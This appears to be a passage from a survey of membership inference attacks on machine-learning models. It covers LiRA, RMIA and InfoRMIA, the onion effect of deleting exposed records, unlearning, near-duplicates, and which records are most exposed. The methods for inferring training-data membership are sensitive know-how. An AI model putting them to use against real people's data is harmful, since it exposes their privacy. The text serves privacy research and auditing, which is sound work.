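LiRA takes a lot of computation because the attacker needs enough reference models to estimate the curves. Carlini and colleagues used 256 for CIFAR-10 and found little benefit beyond 64, but the attack weakened quickly below that. If the attacker trains half of the models on the target record, a new target may require new models. The "offline" version takes less computation. None of its reference models is trained on the target record, so the attacker can prepare them in advance. The attacker then has only the curve for non-members, and checks whether the target model's score is unusually high for a non-member.

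Zarifzadeh, Liu and Shokri (2023), in *Low-Cost High-Power Membership Inference Attacks*, designed an attack called RMIA that makes better use of a few reference models. It compares the target record with many other records from the same population. For the target record *x* and each comparison record *z*, the attacker calculates

[*p*(*x*) in the target model / average *p*(*x*) in the reference models] ÷ [*p*(*z*) in the target model / average *p*(*z*) in the reference models]

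where *p* is the probability of the correct label. The record's score is the share of comparison records for which this number reaches a chosen threshold of at least 1.

Suppose the target model gives the odd bee's label a probability of 90% and the reference models give it 45% on average, so its ratio is 2. A typical comparison picture might have 96% and 94%, a ratio of 1.02. If the odd bee's ratio is higher than those of 98% of the comparison pictures, its score is 0.98. The comparison pictures show how large a ratio can arise by chance, so the attacker relies less on having many reference models.

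These are Zarifzadeh and colleagues' results for CIFAR-10 at a false-positive rate of 0.01%, which is stricter than the rate used above:

| Reference models | Members caught by LiRA | Members caught by RMIA |
|---|---|---|
| 1, offline | 0.48% | 1.19% |
| 4, offline | 0.97% | 2.91% |
| 127, offline | 1.37% | 4.18% |
| 254, half trained on the record | 3.39% | 4.31% |

RMIA's relative lead is largest in the offline tests and much smaller when half of 254 reference models train on the record. On CIFAR-100, LiRA had a slightly higher AUC with 254 models. Using the original code, Zarifzadeh and colleagues found that offline LiRA performed much worse than Carlini and colleagues had reported.

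RMIA's score is a count, which limits its precision. With 1,000 comparison records it can only move in steps of 0.001, so many records may tie for the top score. Tao and Shokri (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Membership Inference for Granular Quantification of Memorization*, replaced the count with an average of logarithms. Their attack, InfoRMIA, gives each record the score

log(*p*(*x*) in the target model / average *p*(*x*) in the reference models) + *K*

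where *K* measures how much the target model's outputs on the comparison records differ from the reference models' outputs. For a single target model, *K* is the same for every record, so it has no effect on their ranking. The attacker is then simply ranking records by how much more probability the target model gives to the correct label than the reference models do.

With four reference models and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, InfoRMIA identified 5.8% of CIFAR-10 members, compared with 0.12% for LiRA and none for RMIA. On a collection of news articles, the figures were 12% for InfoRMIA, 1.8% for LiRA and at most 1.6% for RMIA. The three attacks had similar AUCs on CIFAR-10, between 0.82 and 0.84, so they differed mainly in how well they identified the most exposed members.

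RMIA's true-positive rate of zero is hard to reconcile with the 2.91% that Zarifzadeh and colleagues reported at an even stricter false-positive rate, also with four reference models. The earlier test used altered copies of each picture in training and in the attack, but Tao and Shokri's did not. Ties at the top of RMIA's ranking probably contributed too. The result is good evidence that rounding the score can hide exposed records, but weaker evidence of how much better InfoRMIA is in general.

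Others have adapted LiRA to text. *Membership Inference Attacks on Sequence Models* (Rossi, Aerni and colleagues, 2025), for example, accounts for how a model's losses on different tokens vary together.

### How well LiRA works under realistic conditions

LiRA can work even when the attacker doesn't know some details of how the target model was trained. Carlini and colleagues found that it worked just as well when the reference models and the target model had no training records in common. When they attacked publicly available CIFAR-10 models, using a different type of network for the reference models lowered the share of members caught only slightly, for example from 5% to 4%. Training the reference models on pictures from a different source weakened the attack more.

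Jebreel, Khalil and colleagues (2026) are more doubtful. In *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, they argue that earlier tests used models that were far too confident about their training records. Their own standard CIFAR-10 model had an average loss 71 times higher on test pictures than on training pictures, although its accuracy was only about six percentage points lower on the test pictures. Three of these researchers also wrote the sceptical review discussed in section 1.

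They retrained the model with stronger measures against overfitting, such as more varied distortions of the training images and a larger penalty on big weights. In a third version, they also started from a network already trained on ImageNet. Each test used 256 reference models.

| CIFAR-10 model | Test accuracy | Test loss / training loss | Members caught at a 0.1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
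| Standard training | 93.6% | 71 | 10.3% |
| Stronger measures against overfitting | 94.1% | 1.9 | 2.7% |
| The same, starting from a pre-trained network | 97.0% | 1.4 | 0.5% |

The second model shows why label memorisation is only a lower bound. Average label memorisation equals the gap between training and test accuracy (section 2). That gap fell by only about a quarter, from 6.3 to 4.7 points, while the share of members caught fell by nearly three-quarters. Much of what LiRA had detected was therefore extra confidence on training pictures, which developers can reduce without losing accuracy.

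Carlini and colleagues found that CIFAR-10 models with the same gap between training and test accuracy could differ a hundredfold in the share of members caught. The ratio of test loss to training loss is more informative than the accuracy gap because loss also reflects the model's confidence. Jebreel and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.78 between this ratio and LiRA's success across 41 combinations of model and training method.

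They also took away an advantage that earlier tests had given the attacker. Researchers usually set LiRA's threshold using the target model's outputs on records whose membership they already know. A real attacker has to set it using the reference models, and it may not transfer well. When Jebreel and colleagues aimed for a false-positive rate of 0.001% on the second model, the average rate was 0.033%. This is how precision changed at that setting:

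| CIFAR-10 model | Correct accusations if 10% of candidates are members | Correct accusations if 1% are members |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 99.5% | 94.7% |
| Stronger measures against overfitting | 90.9% | 66.5% |
| The same, starting from a pre-trained network | 70.8% | 49.1% |

On the second model, an attacker could recover some of the loss by estimating one standard deviation for all records instead of a separate one for each. This attack had 96.7% precision when a tenth of the candidates were members. It also identified nearly three times as many members, though still only 0.6% of them.

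Jebreel and colleagues' last objection is that LiRA flags different records when researchers repeat the whole experiment. They ran it 12 times on CIFAR-10, changing only the random seed, and each time listed every picture that the attack identified in at least one model at the 0.001% setting. Any two lists had about half their pictures in common, but only 367 of the 4,833 pictures flagged at least once were on all 12. They conclude that a record's vulnerability depends on chance events in training as well as on the record itself.

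That conclusion is reasonable, but the overlap figure exaggerates the instability. Adding runs can only shrink the set of pictures that appear on every list, and a tiny change can push a picture near the threshold off a list. The attack's ranking of all the pictures was much more stable, with an average rank correlation of 0.83 between runs. Of the pictures that were in the top 1% in only some runs, about 90% still ranked in the top 6% when they dropped out. Jebreel and colleagues therefore recommend LiRA for ranking records by risk rather than for drawing up a definitive list from one run. They add that unstable lists do not make any particular deployed model safe, because an attacker needs to succeed only against that model.

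## How concentrated the risk is and how it depends on other records

LiRA ranks records in much the same order from one run to the next, so researchers can measure how much of its success comes from the highest-ranked records. Carlini, Papernot and colleagues (2022) did this for CIFAR-10 in *The Privacy Onion Effect*, then tested how deleting the most exposed records affects the rest.

They trained 200,000 models, each on a random half of the 50,000 training pictures. Training took 16 seconds per model on one graphics processor, or about 1,000 hours in total. A picture's attack-success score is the share of models for which LiRA correctly inferred whether the picture was in the training half. The attack's advantage on that picture is twice the score, minus 1.

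### The most exposed tenth

At a false-positive rate of 0.01%, the attack caught 1.5% of members across the whole dataset. Among the 45,000 pictures with the lowest scores, it caught only 0.1%. If the attacker tries every picture once when it is a member, the expected numbers of successes are

all pictures: 50,000 × 1.5% = 750

the 45,000 least exposed: 45,000 × 0.1% = 45

the 5,000 most exposed: 750 − 45 = 705

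The most exposed tenth therefore accounted for 705 of the 750 successes, or 94%. The published rates are rounded, so the true share could be from about 91% to 97%. The attack succeeded on about 14% of the pictures in this tenth.

Other pictures were still at some risk. When Carlini and colleagues picked ten at random, the attack's average advantage was 0.34, which means it was right about two-thirds of the time. But the evidence on such pictures is rarely strong enough for an attacker who will tolerate only one false accusation per 10,000 non-members.

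### Deleting the most exposed pictures

Even when a tenth of the records carry nearly all the risk, deleting them can leave the others more exposed. The researchers removed the 5,000 most exposed pictures and trained new models on random halves of the other 45,000. The new models were at most two percentage points less accurate. If the deletion had not changed the other pictures' exposure, the attack should have caught 0.1% of the remaining members, but it caught 0.6%.

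| | Members caught | Expected successes |
|---|---|---|
| All 50,000 pictures, before deletion | 1.5% | 750 |
| The 45,000 least exposed, before deletion | 0.1% | 45 |
| The same 45,000, after deletion and retraining | 0.6% | 270 |

Deletion still helped overall, since the number of successful attacks fell from 750 to 270. But about 225 of those 270 were new successes, on pictures that had seemed safe. Carlini and colleagues call this the privacy onion effect, because removing one layer of exposed records uncovers another. They also found it on CIFAR-100.

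The sixfold increase may be somewhat overstated. The expected rate of 0.1% comes from a threshold set for the whole dataset, and a single threshold gives different records different false-positive rates (section 1). The 45,000 pictures may have had a rate below 0.01% at that threshold, in which case the second measurement was more lenient. However, individual pictures' scores do not depend on a shared threshold, and some of these also rose a lot. For the ten pictures with the largest increases, leaving out any with duplicates, the average advantage rose from 0.42 to 0.80.

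### Explanations that the researchers ruled out

Noisy measurement probably doesn't explain the effect. It could have if some exposed pictures had scored low by luck the first time and shown their true exposure the second time, but the scores were highly repeatable. Carlini and colleagues calculated every score twice, from two separate sets of 100,000 models. The scores had a correlation of 0.9998, and 4,974 of the 5,000 most exposed pictures were the same in both sets.

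A model might also memorise each record more when it trains on fewer records. To test this, the researchers removed 5,000 random pictures instead, and in a separate test the 5,000 least exposed. Neither removal changed the attack's success much.

The researchers also tested whether a network has limited room for memorising, so that deleting some memorised pictures frees space for others. They replaced the deleted pictures with 5,000 from CIFAR-100 and gave these random labels, which a network can only learn by memorising. If freed space were the cause, the new pictures should have filled it and made the other 45,000 safe again, but the 45,000 stayed about as exposed as they were without the new pictures.

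CIFAR-10 has many near-identical pictures, which can hide one another's influence. The researchers removed 5,275 duplicates and repeated the experiment, and the effect remained.

Deleting 100 pictures at a time and recalculating the ranking after each of 50 rounds didn't help either. The attack did about as well on the final 45,000 pictures as before, because more than 80% of the deleted pictures had also been removed in the single large deletion.

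### How neighbours mask one another

Carlini and colleagues attribute this to unusual records masking similar ones. Suppose a dataset contains section 2's odd photograph of a bee, seen from behind and half hidden by a petal, and a second photograph of a bee seen from behind but in full view. Models trained with the second photograph label it correctly 99% of the time. Models trained without it are still right 80% of the time, because they have learned from the first photograph what a bee looks like from behind. The second photograph's label memorisation is the difference, 0.19.

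If the developer deletes the odd bee, models trained without the second photograph might label it correctly only 50% of the time. Its label memorisation is then 0.49, and its exposure must be at least that high (section 5). The photograph hasn't changed, but models can no longer learn its label as well from the other records. The masking can be stronger in one direction than the other. The second photograph has no petal, so it may do little to help models label the odd bee, which is why the odd bee was so exposed to begin with.

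To test this explanation, the researchers looked for the pictures that masked a given target. For every other picture in the dataset, they measured how well the attack worked on the target in the models trained without that picture. If the attack worked unusually well, that picture had probably been masking the target. They then deleted the 25 pictures with the strongest effect.

| Target pictures | Pictures deleted | Average advantage before | Average advantage after |
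|---|---|---|---|
| Ten from the second layer | 5,000 most exposed | 0.42 | 0.80 |
| The same ten | 25 chosen neighbours | 0.42 | 0.64 |
| Ten random pictures | 25 chosen neighbours | 0.34 | 0.42 |
| Ten of the safest pictures | 25 chosen neighbours | 0.02 | 0.14 |

For the second-layer pictures, deleting 25 neighbours raised the advantage by 0.22, more than half the increase from deleting all 5,000. For random pictures, the increase was only 0.08. Masking is therefore mostly local, which also explains why the CIFAR-100 pictures had no effect, since they were too different from the CIFAR-10 pictures to mask them.

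These second-layer pictures are extreme cases, because the researchers chose the ones whose exposure had risen most. Masking also extends beyond the second layer. The advantage on the safest pictures rose by 0.12 on average and reached 0.22 on some of them.

Carlini and colleagues compare the effect to a support vector machine, a classifier that separates two classes with a boundary as far as possible from the nearest training records. Only those nearest records, the support vectors, determine the boundary. Removing any other record leaves it unchanged, so the model can reveal the membership of support vectors but not of the rest. If the developer deletes all the support vectors and retrains, the boundary moves and other records become support vectors. Neural networks work very differently, so this is only an analogy, but it shows how records can become exposed without changing themselves.

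### Other data and models

*MIST* (2023), a paper about a defence against membership attacks, also tried deleting exposed records. On CIFAR-100, with an older type of image network, an attack caught 25.7% of 20,000 members at a false-positive rate of 1%. The researchers expected the attack to catch 20.7% of members after they deleted the 1,000 most exposed pictures, but it caught 26.5%.

Their expected figure is too low because it assumes that the attack had caught all 1,000 deleted pictures, while their results suggest it had caught about 74%. Correcting for this and for the smaller number of remaining members gives an expected rate of about 23%. The same calculation for CIFAR-10 gives 18%, compared with a measured rate of 19.1%. The onion effect is therefore visible on CIFAR-100 but slight on CIFAR-10. One reason may be that the CIFAR-10 test used a much laxer threshold, at which less of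 the attack's success depends on a few records.

Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, found similar layers in a language model, although they measured whether the model would output a record rather than whether an attacker could detect its membership. They inserted email addresses into Wikipedia text, each one once, and used it to train GPT-2-XL, which has 1.5 billion weights. They gave the model 25,000 prompts, deleted every address it produced, and retrained it from the same starting point. The new model produced addresses that the first had not. It took four rounds of deletion and retraining before the same prompts produced no more addresses.

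Chance differences between training runs did not account for this. Borkar and colleagues also retrained the model five times without deleting anything, and in every comparison more new addresses appeared after deletion than without it. The original model could already predict most of the new addresses relatively easily, so they had probably been close to appearing in its output.

Masking cannot explain all of their results. Deleting a random tenth of the addresses also made others extractable, whereas random deletions made little difference on CIFAR-10. Adding addresses increased the number of existing ones that could be extracted, in one case more than sevenfold. Masking should have had the opposite effect. Similar text can help a model reproduce a passage while making the passage's membership harder to detect, as section 2 explained for duplicates.

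Two smaller experiments are closer to the original finding. *Second-Order Information Matters* (2024) deleted the most exposed examples from the training data of a language model with 125 million weights, and some examples that had seemed safe became more exposed. Random deletions caused no significant change. *Understanding Data Importance in Machine Learning Attacks* (2024) scored records by their importance to a model instead of their exposure. Removing the 10,000 most important records made the others more important, but removing unimportant ones did not.

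The evidence from synthetic data, meaning records that a model generates to resemble real ones, is more mixed. *Achilles' Heels* (2023) left open whether deleting exposed records would protect the others in this setting. *Empirical Evaluation of Structured Synthetic Data Privacy Metrics* (2025) removed up to 10% of the records as outliers before training the generators. Most attacks then had little success on Texas hospital records, but on two sets of census records only one type of attack became much weaker.

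The paper suggests that the hospital outliers were easier targets because most columns in that dataset have only a few possible values. It did not track individual records, so some may have become more exposed even as the attacks weakened overall. Still, deletion seems to have worked better on the hospital data than on CIFAR-10, so the strength of the onion effect probably varies a lot between datasets.

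### The same record in different datasets

If neighbours affect exposure, a record's risk can change from one dataset to another. The version of the membership game in section 1 that repeats the game with one record hides this variation, because it averages over different sets of other records. Carlini and colleagues' scores also hide it, because they average over random halves of CIFAR-10.

Guépin, Krco and colleagues (2024), in *Lost in the Averages*, measured how much this averaging hides. They trained half the models with the target record and half with a substitute, keeping the other records fixed and otherwise varying only the random starting weights. They then compared each record's risk in this setup with the usual average over many datasets.

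For a synthetic-data generator trained on 1,000 census records, a record counted as high-risk if the attack's AUC on it was above 0.8. The usual average put 94% of the high-risk records below that threshold. For a classifier trained on 10,000 CIFAR-10 pictures, it missed 40% of the high-risk records.

Counting records on either side of a threshold exaggerates the disagreement, because a record with AUCs of 0.81 and 0.79 counts as a miss. The typical difference in AUC was about 0.07 in both tests. Among the census records, the difference exceeded 0.1 for 15% and was at most 0.26. Guépin and colleagues suspect that averages are more reliable for large datasets, because a record that is unusual in one large sample will usually be unusual in another. A record's own content still matters, but an average can be far from the actual risk to some people, especially in small datasets.

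### Deletion requests

European data-protection law gives people the right to have their personal data erased, often called the right to be forgotten. Deleting a record from the training data does not change a model already trained on it, as *Technical Report for the Forgotten-by-Design Project* (Brännvall, Adomaitis and colleagues, 2025) explains. The most thorough remedy is to retrain the model without that record. This protects the person whose record is removed but, because of the onion effect, can increase the exposure of people whose records remain.

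The danger of deleting records depends on which ones are removed. Deleting 5,000 random pictures from CIFAR-10 hardly changed the membership attack's success, so a few ordinary deletion requests may do little harm. But Carlini and colleagues point out that people who learn they are highly exposed may be the most likely to ask for deletion. They also suggest that an attacker could request the deletion of particular records to expose a chosen person. They did not test this, and the attacker would need the authority to withdraw those records and a way to find out which ones to choose.

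Fu, Naderloui and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning*, looked at retained records as a whole. After the model was retrained without some of its data, an attack correctly labelled 90.9% of the retained CIFAR-10 pictures as members, up from 80.3%. The rate rose by 7 to 11 points on three other image datasets. These true-positive rates are weak evidence that the retained records had become more exposed, because they have no matching false-positive rates, and an attack that labelled more records as members, whether or not they were, would give the same result.

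Retraining takes a lot of computation, so many developers would prefer approximate unlearning, which adjusts the existing model to reduce a record's influence. *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations* (2024) used several such methods to remove 200 pictures at a time from CIFAR-10 models. With the worst method, a membership attack became more successful on nearly 70% of the retained pictures examined. The paper links this to the onion effect. It also gives a simpler reason, which is that many of these methods keep training on the retained records and can overfit the model to them.

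Deletion also gives an opportunity to an attacker who can query the model before and after it. *Dual-View Inference Attack* (2025) shows that the two sets of answers together reveal more about the retained records than one set does. Fu and colleagues found that their attack, which uses both sets, was up to 22.7% more accurate on retained records than the best attack on a single version. This leak comes from access to both versions, so it could occur even if the new model leaks no more than the old one.

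### Audits that go out of date

In a privacy audit, a developer attacks their own model to find out which records are exposed. Carlini and colleagues argue that the results apply only to that model and the exact dataset it was trained on. If a record gets a low score, the developer might decide that it does not need to be removed from the model, or its owner might decide not to ask for removal. But the record could become more exposed after other people's records are deleted. Planted data can also raise the exposure of other people's records.

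Brännvall and colleagues report that the European Data Protection Board, which brings together Europe's privacy regulators, wants developers to reassess regularly whether their models are anonymous. The onion effect is a good reason to do so, but not every change to a dataset requires a new audit. The CIFAR-10 scores were extremely stable while the data stayed the same, and random deletions barely affected the overall result. A new audit matters most after a developer deletes highly exposed records or close neighbours of other records. A developer who wants protection that does not depend on which other records are present needs a formal guarantee such as differential privacy (see section 9).

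### Duplicates and near-duplicate families

Duplicates are the strongest form of masking. When Carlini and colleagues removed duplicates from CIFAR-10, some of the remaining pictures became much more exposed. The five with the largest increases had each been masked by just one or two duplicates. Deleting these raised the average advantage by 0.42.

Developers cannot protect a record by copying it, because a copy masks the original only if it can be in the training data when the original is not. If a developer duplicates somebody's record, both copies are included or neither is. The attacker then has to distinguish a model trained on two copies from one trained on none, which is easier than detecting a single copy.

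Near-duplicates can also lead an attacker to identify the wrong record as training data. News sites often publish slightly different versions of the same agency story. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) call such a group a near-duplicate family in *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference*. They took 200 families from CC-News, a collection of online news articles, and trained 128 copies of Pythia, a language model with 2.8 billion weights. They separately varied whether each target article was in the training data and whether other members of its family were.

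LiRA's threshold was set in the usual way, to wrongly flag 1% of absent articles, using models trained on neither the article nor its near-duplicates. The attack then wrongly flagged 99.7% of absent articles that had a near-duplicate in the training data. For articles without near-duplicates, the false-positive rate was close to the intended 1%. On Wikipedia passages, near-duplicates raised the false-positive rate from 1.4% to 81%.

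Removing close duplicates before training did not solve the problem. Liu and colleagues deleted articles that shared at least about 80% of their five-token sequences with another article and retrained the model, but many looser variants remained. At a threshold meant to give 5% false positives, the attack still wrongly flagged at least 92% of the articles that were not in the training data but had such variants there. The rate was only 10% when the variants were paraphrases with almost no wording in common, so shared wording was the main cause of the errors.

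To see what the attack was detecting, the researchers compared models in three ways. The figures are AUCs:

| Model | Exact record in or out, no family present | Family in or out, exact record absent | Exact record in or out, family present |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 classifier | 0.56 | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Language model, CC-News | 0.87 | 0.98 | 0.75 |
| Text classifier, AG-News | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.53 |
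| Language model, AG-News | 1.00 | 0.89 | 1.00 |

In the classifiers, the family of near-duplicates almost completely masked the exact record. As the bee example suggests, it raised a picture's score mainly in models that had not trained on that picture. With eight near-duplicates present, the gap between the average scores of models trained with and without a picture shrank from 1.34 to 0.10 standard deviations. The effect was very local, as in the onion study, and hardly changed the exposure of even the nearest other pictures in the same class.

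Language models still showed a trace of the exact text. The two AG-News tests used the same network, GPT-2, and the same news articles, so the difference comes from the task. A classifier needs only the topic label, which it can learn from near-duplicates, while a language model learns the wording, which near-duplicates only partly supply. Similarly, in Meeus and colleagues' experiment in section 2, near-duplicates reduced a text's with-and-without score but did not eliminate it.

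Near-duplicates help an attacker who wants to detect a group of similar records rather than one particular record. *Mosaic Memory* (2024) inserted repeated sequences of text into the training data of a language model with 1.3 billion weights. A membership attack on these sequences had an AUC of 0.90 when the repeats were identical and 0.87 when four tokens differed between them. So if a patient has two nearly identical X-rays, an attacker may be able to tell that the patient was in the training data without being able to tell which X-ray was used.

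An author has a harder task proving that a company used one particular version of an article. An auditor can correct the threshold by training reference models on the near-duplicates too, but has to find enough of them. In Liu and colleagues' tests with families of eight, the false-positive rate was 70% when the auditor included one near-duplicate, 19% with two, and 6% with four, close to the intended 5%. On the open web, an auditor can seldom know how many versions exist. Liu and colleagues recommend that auditors who cannot rule out near-duplicates report only that the model trained on the text or something very similar, and rely on the developer's data records to establish which version it was.

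## What the exposed records have in common and how well exposure can be predicted

While the rest of the data stay the same, the same records come out as the most exposed time after time (section 6), so part of the explanation must lie in the records themselves. The usual answer is that exposed records are atypical. In Feldman's theory that word means a record from a rare but useful subpopulation, but other researchers use it for at least five kinds of record:

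1. A record from a rare class, such as one of five X-rays of an unusual tumour among thousands that show pneumonia.
2. A record from a rare subpopulation of a common class, such as section 2's bee seen from behind and half hidden by a petal.
3. A mislabelled record, such as a cat photograph labelled "chair".
4. An ambiguous record, which could reasonably have more than one label, such as a picture of a bee on a sunflower.
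5. A record from outside the distribution, which does not belong in the dataset at all, such as an X-ray of a hand among chest X-rays.

The link with exposure is clearest for mislabelled records. There is also good evidence for rare classes and for unusual records that the model manages to learn. Ambiguous records seem only slightly more exposed than average, and the argument that records from outside the distribution are more exposed is mostly theoretical.

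### Rare classes

Hu, Pang and colleagues, in *Unveiling Privacy Risks in the Long Tail*, made some classes of CIFAR-10 artificially rare. The largest class, aeroplanes, had 2,500 training pictures, and each successive class was smaller by a fixed ratio. The imbalance factor is the size of the largest class divided by the size of the smallest, so at a factor of 500 the smallest class, trucks, had five pictures. They attacked each of ten target models with LiRA, using 63 reference models, and averaged the results.

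The paper's main finding, called the amplification effect, is that the attack caught a larger share of the members of rarer classes. When all classes were the same size, LiRA caught about 16% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. At an imbalance factor of 500, it caught 1% of the aeroplanes and every truck. The model's test accuracy was 93% on aeroplanes and 3.5% on trucks.

The figure for trucks is less impressive than it looks. With five non-members, a single false alarm is already a false-positive rate of 20%, so the attacker can only set the threshold above all five. Even random scores would then catch a sixth of the members, because any one member has a one-in-six chance of outscoring five non-members. The same calculation for three of the classes gives a fairer comparison:

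| Class | Training pictures | Members caught | Members that random scores would catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aeroplanes | 2,500 | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| Deer | about 158 | 26.8% | 0.6% |
| Trucks | 5 | 100% | 17% |

Amplification is therefore real, and the deer are the best evidence for it. But the hundredfold difference between aeroplanes and trucks is partly due to the small number of trucks.

The second finding, the convergence effect, may only reflect this problem of small numbers. At an imbalance factor of 100, lowering the false-positive rate from 5% to 0.1% cut the share of aeroplanes caught from 8.3% to 0.5%. The share of trucks caught fell from 45% to 30% as the rate dropped to 2%, then stopped falling. Hu and colleagues conclude that rare classes stay exposed however cautious the attacker is. But there were only 25 trucks, and with 25 non-members, a rate of 5% allows one false alarm and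 any rate below 4% allows none, so the threshold could not get any stricter between 2% and 0.1%.

The polarisation effect is that greater imbalance protects common classes and exposes rare ones. The share of aeroplanes the attack identified fell from 17% in the balanced dataset to 2% at an imbalance factor of 50 and 1% at 500. For trucks it rose from 10% to 61% and then 100%, although it was only 30% at a factor of 100, another sign that results for small classes are noisy. The balanced dataset had about as many pictures in total as the skewed ones, so it had far fewer aeroplanes. Polarisation is therefore mostly the amplification effect again, with one class growing as another shrinks.

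Poor accuracy on rare classes does not fully explain their exposure. Hu and colleagues also adapted a large pre-trained image model to the same data, using techniques designed to help rare classes. Its test accuracy was above 90% on every class, but LiRA still identified 80% of the trucks in the training data.

Exposure also varies between classes of the same size. In the balanced dataset, the attack detected 18% of deer but 10% of trucks. *Effects of Differential Privacy and Data Skewness on Membership Inference Vulnerability* (2019) likewise found that CIFAR-10's cars were less exposed than the average class when all classes were the same size.

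### Unusual pictures in common classes

Khalil, Blanco-Justicia and colleagues (2025), in *Membership Inference Attacks Beyond Overfitting*, studied which CIFAR-10 pictures remain exposed after steps to reduce overfitting. They trained a network with a penalty on large weights and with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. They then selected the training pictures that an attack correctly identified as members at a false-positive rate of 1%.

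In a plot of the network's internal representations of the pictures, the exposed ones lay mainly at the edges of their class's cluster, such as a cat behind a red net, a tiny bird in a large blue sky and a horse with a rider. Heat maps of the pixels behind each prediction suggested that the network often relied on incidental details, such as the people riding on a truck.

This fits the idea of rare subpopulations, but it is weak evidence. The network was 99.9% accurate on its training pictures and 91.8% on new ones, so it was still somewhat overfitted. The attack used only the loss, which is a poor way to find exposed records (section 5), and the results are largely plots and selected pictures. Khalil and colleagues also contradict themselves by listing noisy pictures among the most vulnerable and then describing them as possibly resistant to attack.

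Pollock, Shilov and colleagues (2024) ran a better test in *Free Record-Level Privacy Risk Evaluation Through Artifact-Based Methods*. They trained a network on 25,000 CIFAR-10 pictures for 100 epochs and attacked it using LiRA with 256 reference models. They picked two groups of 100 pictures that still had a high loss at epoch 11, when the network had learned the general patterns but memorised little. By the end of training, the network had fitted one group almost perfectly but still had a fairly high loss on the other.

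| Pictures | Caught by LiRA at a 0.1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|
| Hard at first, fitted by the end | 29% |
| Hard at first, still poorly fitted at the end | 12% |
| Average pictures | 5% |

The first group included a picture of an unusually coloured frog, which the network did not learn until about epoch 70. Feldman's theory describes pictures like this, whose labels the network cannot infer from other pictures but can memorise. The second group probably contains more of the ambiguous pictures. LiRA caught 12% of this group, barely more than the 9.7% it caught across the whole training set (2,435 of 25,000 pictures). The network learned less from these pictures, so training on them left less for an attacker to detect. Texts too garbled for a language model to learn have low memorisation scores for the same reason (section 2).

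### Wrong labels

A mislabelled record pairs an ordinary input with a label that the rest of the data contradict. In *Membership Inference Attacks as Privacy Tools*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave wrong labels to 300 of the 15,000 pictures used to train a CIFAR-10 model. They then ran each of several attacks six times, with different random seeds, at a false-positive rate of 10%.

Over its six runs, LiRA caught nearly all 300, as did a simpler attack that subtracts a single reference model's loss from the target model's loss. Reference models trained without the wrong label give it a very low probability, so even partial memorisation by the target model is easy to detect.

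Two other attacks did worse on the mislabelled pictures than on ordinary ones. Shokri and colleagues' original attack trains a separate classifier to recognise members from the target model's outputs, and the other attack checks whether the model's prediction survives small changes to the picture, such as rotation. Wang and colleagues explain that both attacks learn from examples of members and non-members, and those examples included no mislabelled pictures. A developer who used only these attacks would have rated the mislabelled pictures as relatively safe, although they were the easiest targets.

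### Population groups

If rare records are more exposed, minorities may bear more of the risk. Yaghini, Kulynych and colleagues (2019) pointed out in *Disparate Vulnerability* that a group can be vulnerable to an attack that appears no better than guessing across the whole population, just as a single record can (section 1).

Kulynych, Yaghini and colleagues (2022) define a group's vulnerability as the attacker's advantage on records from that group in *Disparate Vulnerability to Membership Inference Attacks*, a later version of this work. They prove that the vulnerability to the best attacker who knows each record's group equals the total variation distance (section 5) between the model's outputs on the group's members and on its non-members. The group is safe from such an attacker only if the two sets of outputs follow the same distribution. Equal average losses on members and non-members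 are not enough, because a few records may have much higher losses when they are outside the training data.

The theory also links unequal exposure to unequal accuracy. If an attacker sees only whether each prediction is right, a group's vulnerability is the gap between the model's training and test accuracy on that group. Suppose a model has 99% training accuracy on every group, but its test accuracy is 95% for the majority and 80% for a minority. This attacker's advantage is then 0.04 on the majority and 0.19 on the minority. If a developer makes the two gaps equal, both groups become equally exposed to this attacker, but an attacker who also sees the model's probabilities may still do better on one group. Kulynych and colleagues proved that fairness constraints can prevent unequal vulnerability only against limited kinds of attacker.

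They also warn that careless measurements exaggerate the differences between groups, because small groups give noisy results. Suppose a researcher has scores for ten members and ten non-members, all drawn from the same distribution. If the researcher chooses the threshold that best separates the two sets, the attack will appear to have an advantage of about 0.23 on average. With 1,000 of each, the figure would be about 0.03, so the smaller group would look far more exposed even though neither group is.

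Kulynych and colleagues developed statistical tests that allow for this and still found significant differences between groups in realistic models. The 2019 study of data skewness also found that minority groups in a collection of face photographs were more vulnerable, and *Auditing Fairness-Privacy Trade-offs* (2026) found higher leakage for minority subgroups in all its datasets. Some methods for making models fairer reduced the risk to particular subgroups, while others shifted it unevenly between subgroups.

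These are group averages, so they do not show that every member of a minority is highly exposed or that members of the majority are safe. Kulynych and colleagues argue for measuring groups anyway on legal grounds, because an organisation can dismiss the risk to a few individuals as residual and acceptable.

### Why unusual records can be safe

A simple model helps explain why some kinds of atypicality matter more than others. In *Assessing Per-Sample Membership Inference Vulnerability without Retraining*, Dorseuil, Atif and Cappé (2026) analysed linear regression, which could, for example, predict a house's price from its size and age. They found that a record's exposure depends on only two of its properties. The first is its leverage *h*, which measures how far its features are from the average, allowing for how the features usually vary together. The second is its error *ε*, the difference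 between its actual value and the value the true underlying pattern would give.

The loss on a record is the square of the model's error on it. If the developer leaves the record out of training, its loss rises on average by about

2*ε*²*h* / (*n* − *p*)

where *n* is the number of records and *p* the number of features. The two properties multiply, so a record that is unusual in both ways is much more exposed than one that is unusual in only one. Take ten features, *n* − *p* = 1,000 and ordinary noise with a variance of 1. The average leverage is then 10.

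| House | *h* | *ε*² | Expected rise in loss if left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary house, ordinary price | 10 | 1 | 0.02 |
| Unusual house, ordinary error | 40 | 1 | 0.08 |
| Ordinary house, very surprising price | 10 | 9 | 0.18 |
| Unusual house, very surprising price | 40 | 9 | 0.68 |
| Unusual house, price exactly as the pattern predicts | 40 | 0 | 0.003 |

A mislabelled record is like the ordinary house with a surprising price. The record in the last row is far from the rest of the data but almost perfectly safe, because the model can predict its value from the other records. Similarly, a picture from outside the distribution is not necessarily exposed if the model would have labelled it correctly without training on it.

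The rule that atypical records are exposed had many exceptions in Pollock and colleagues' experiment on neural networks. Even in the most exposed group they tested, pictures that were hard to fit at first but well fitted by the end, the LiRA attack missed 71%. An unusual record may also have a near-duplicate that masks it (section 6).

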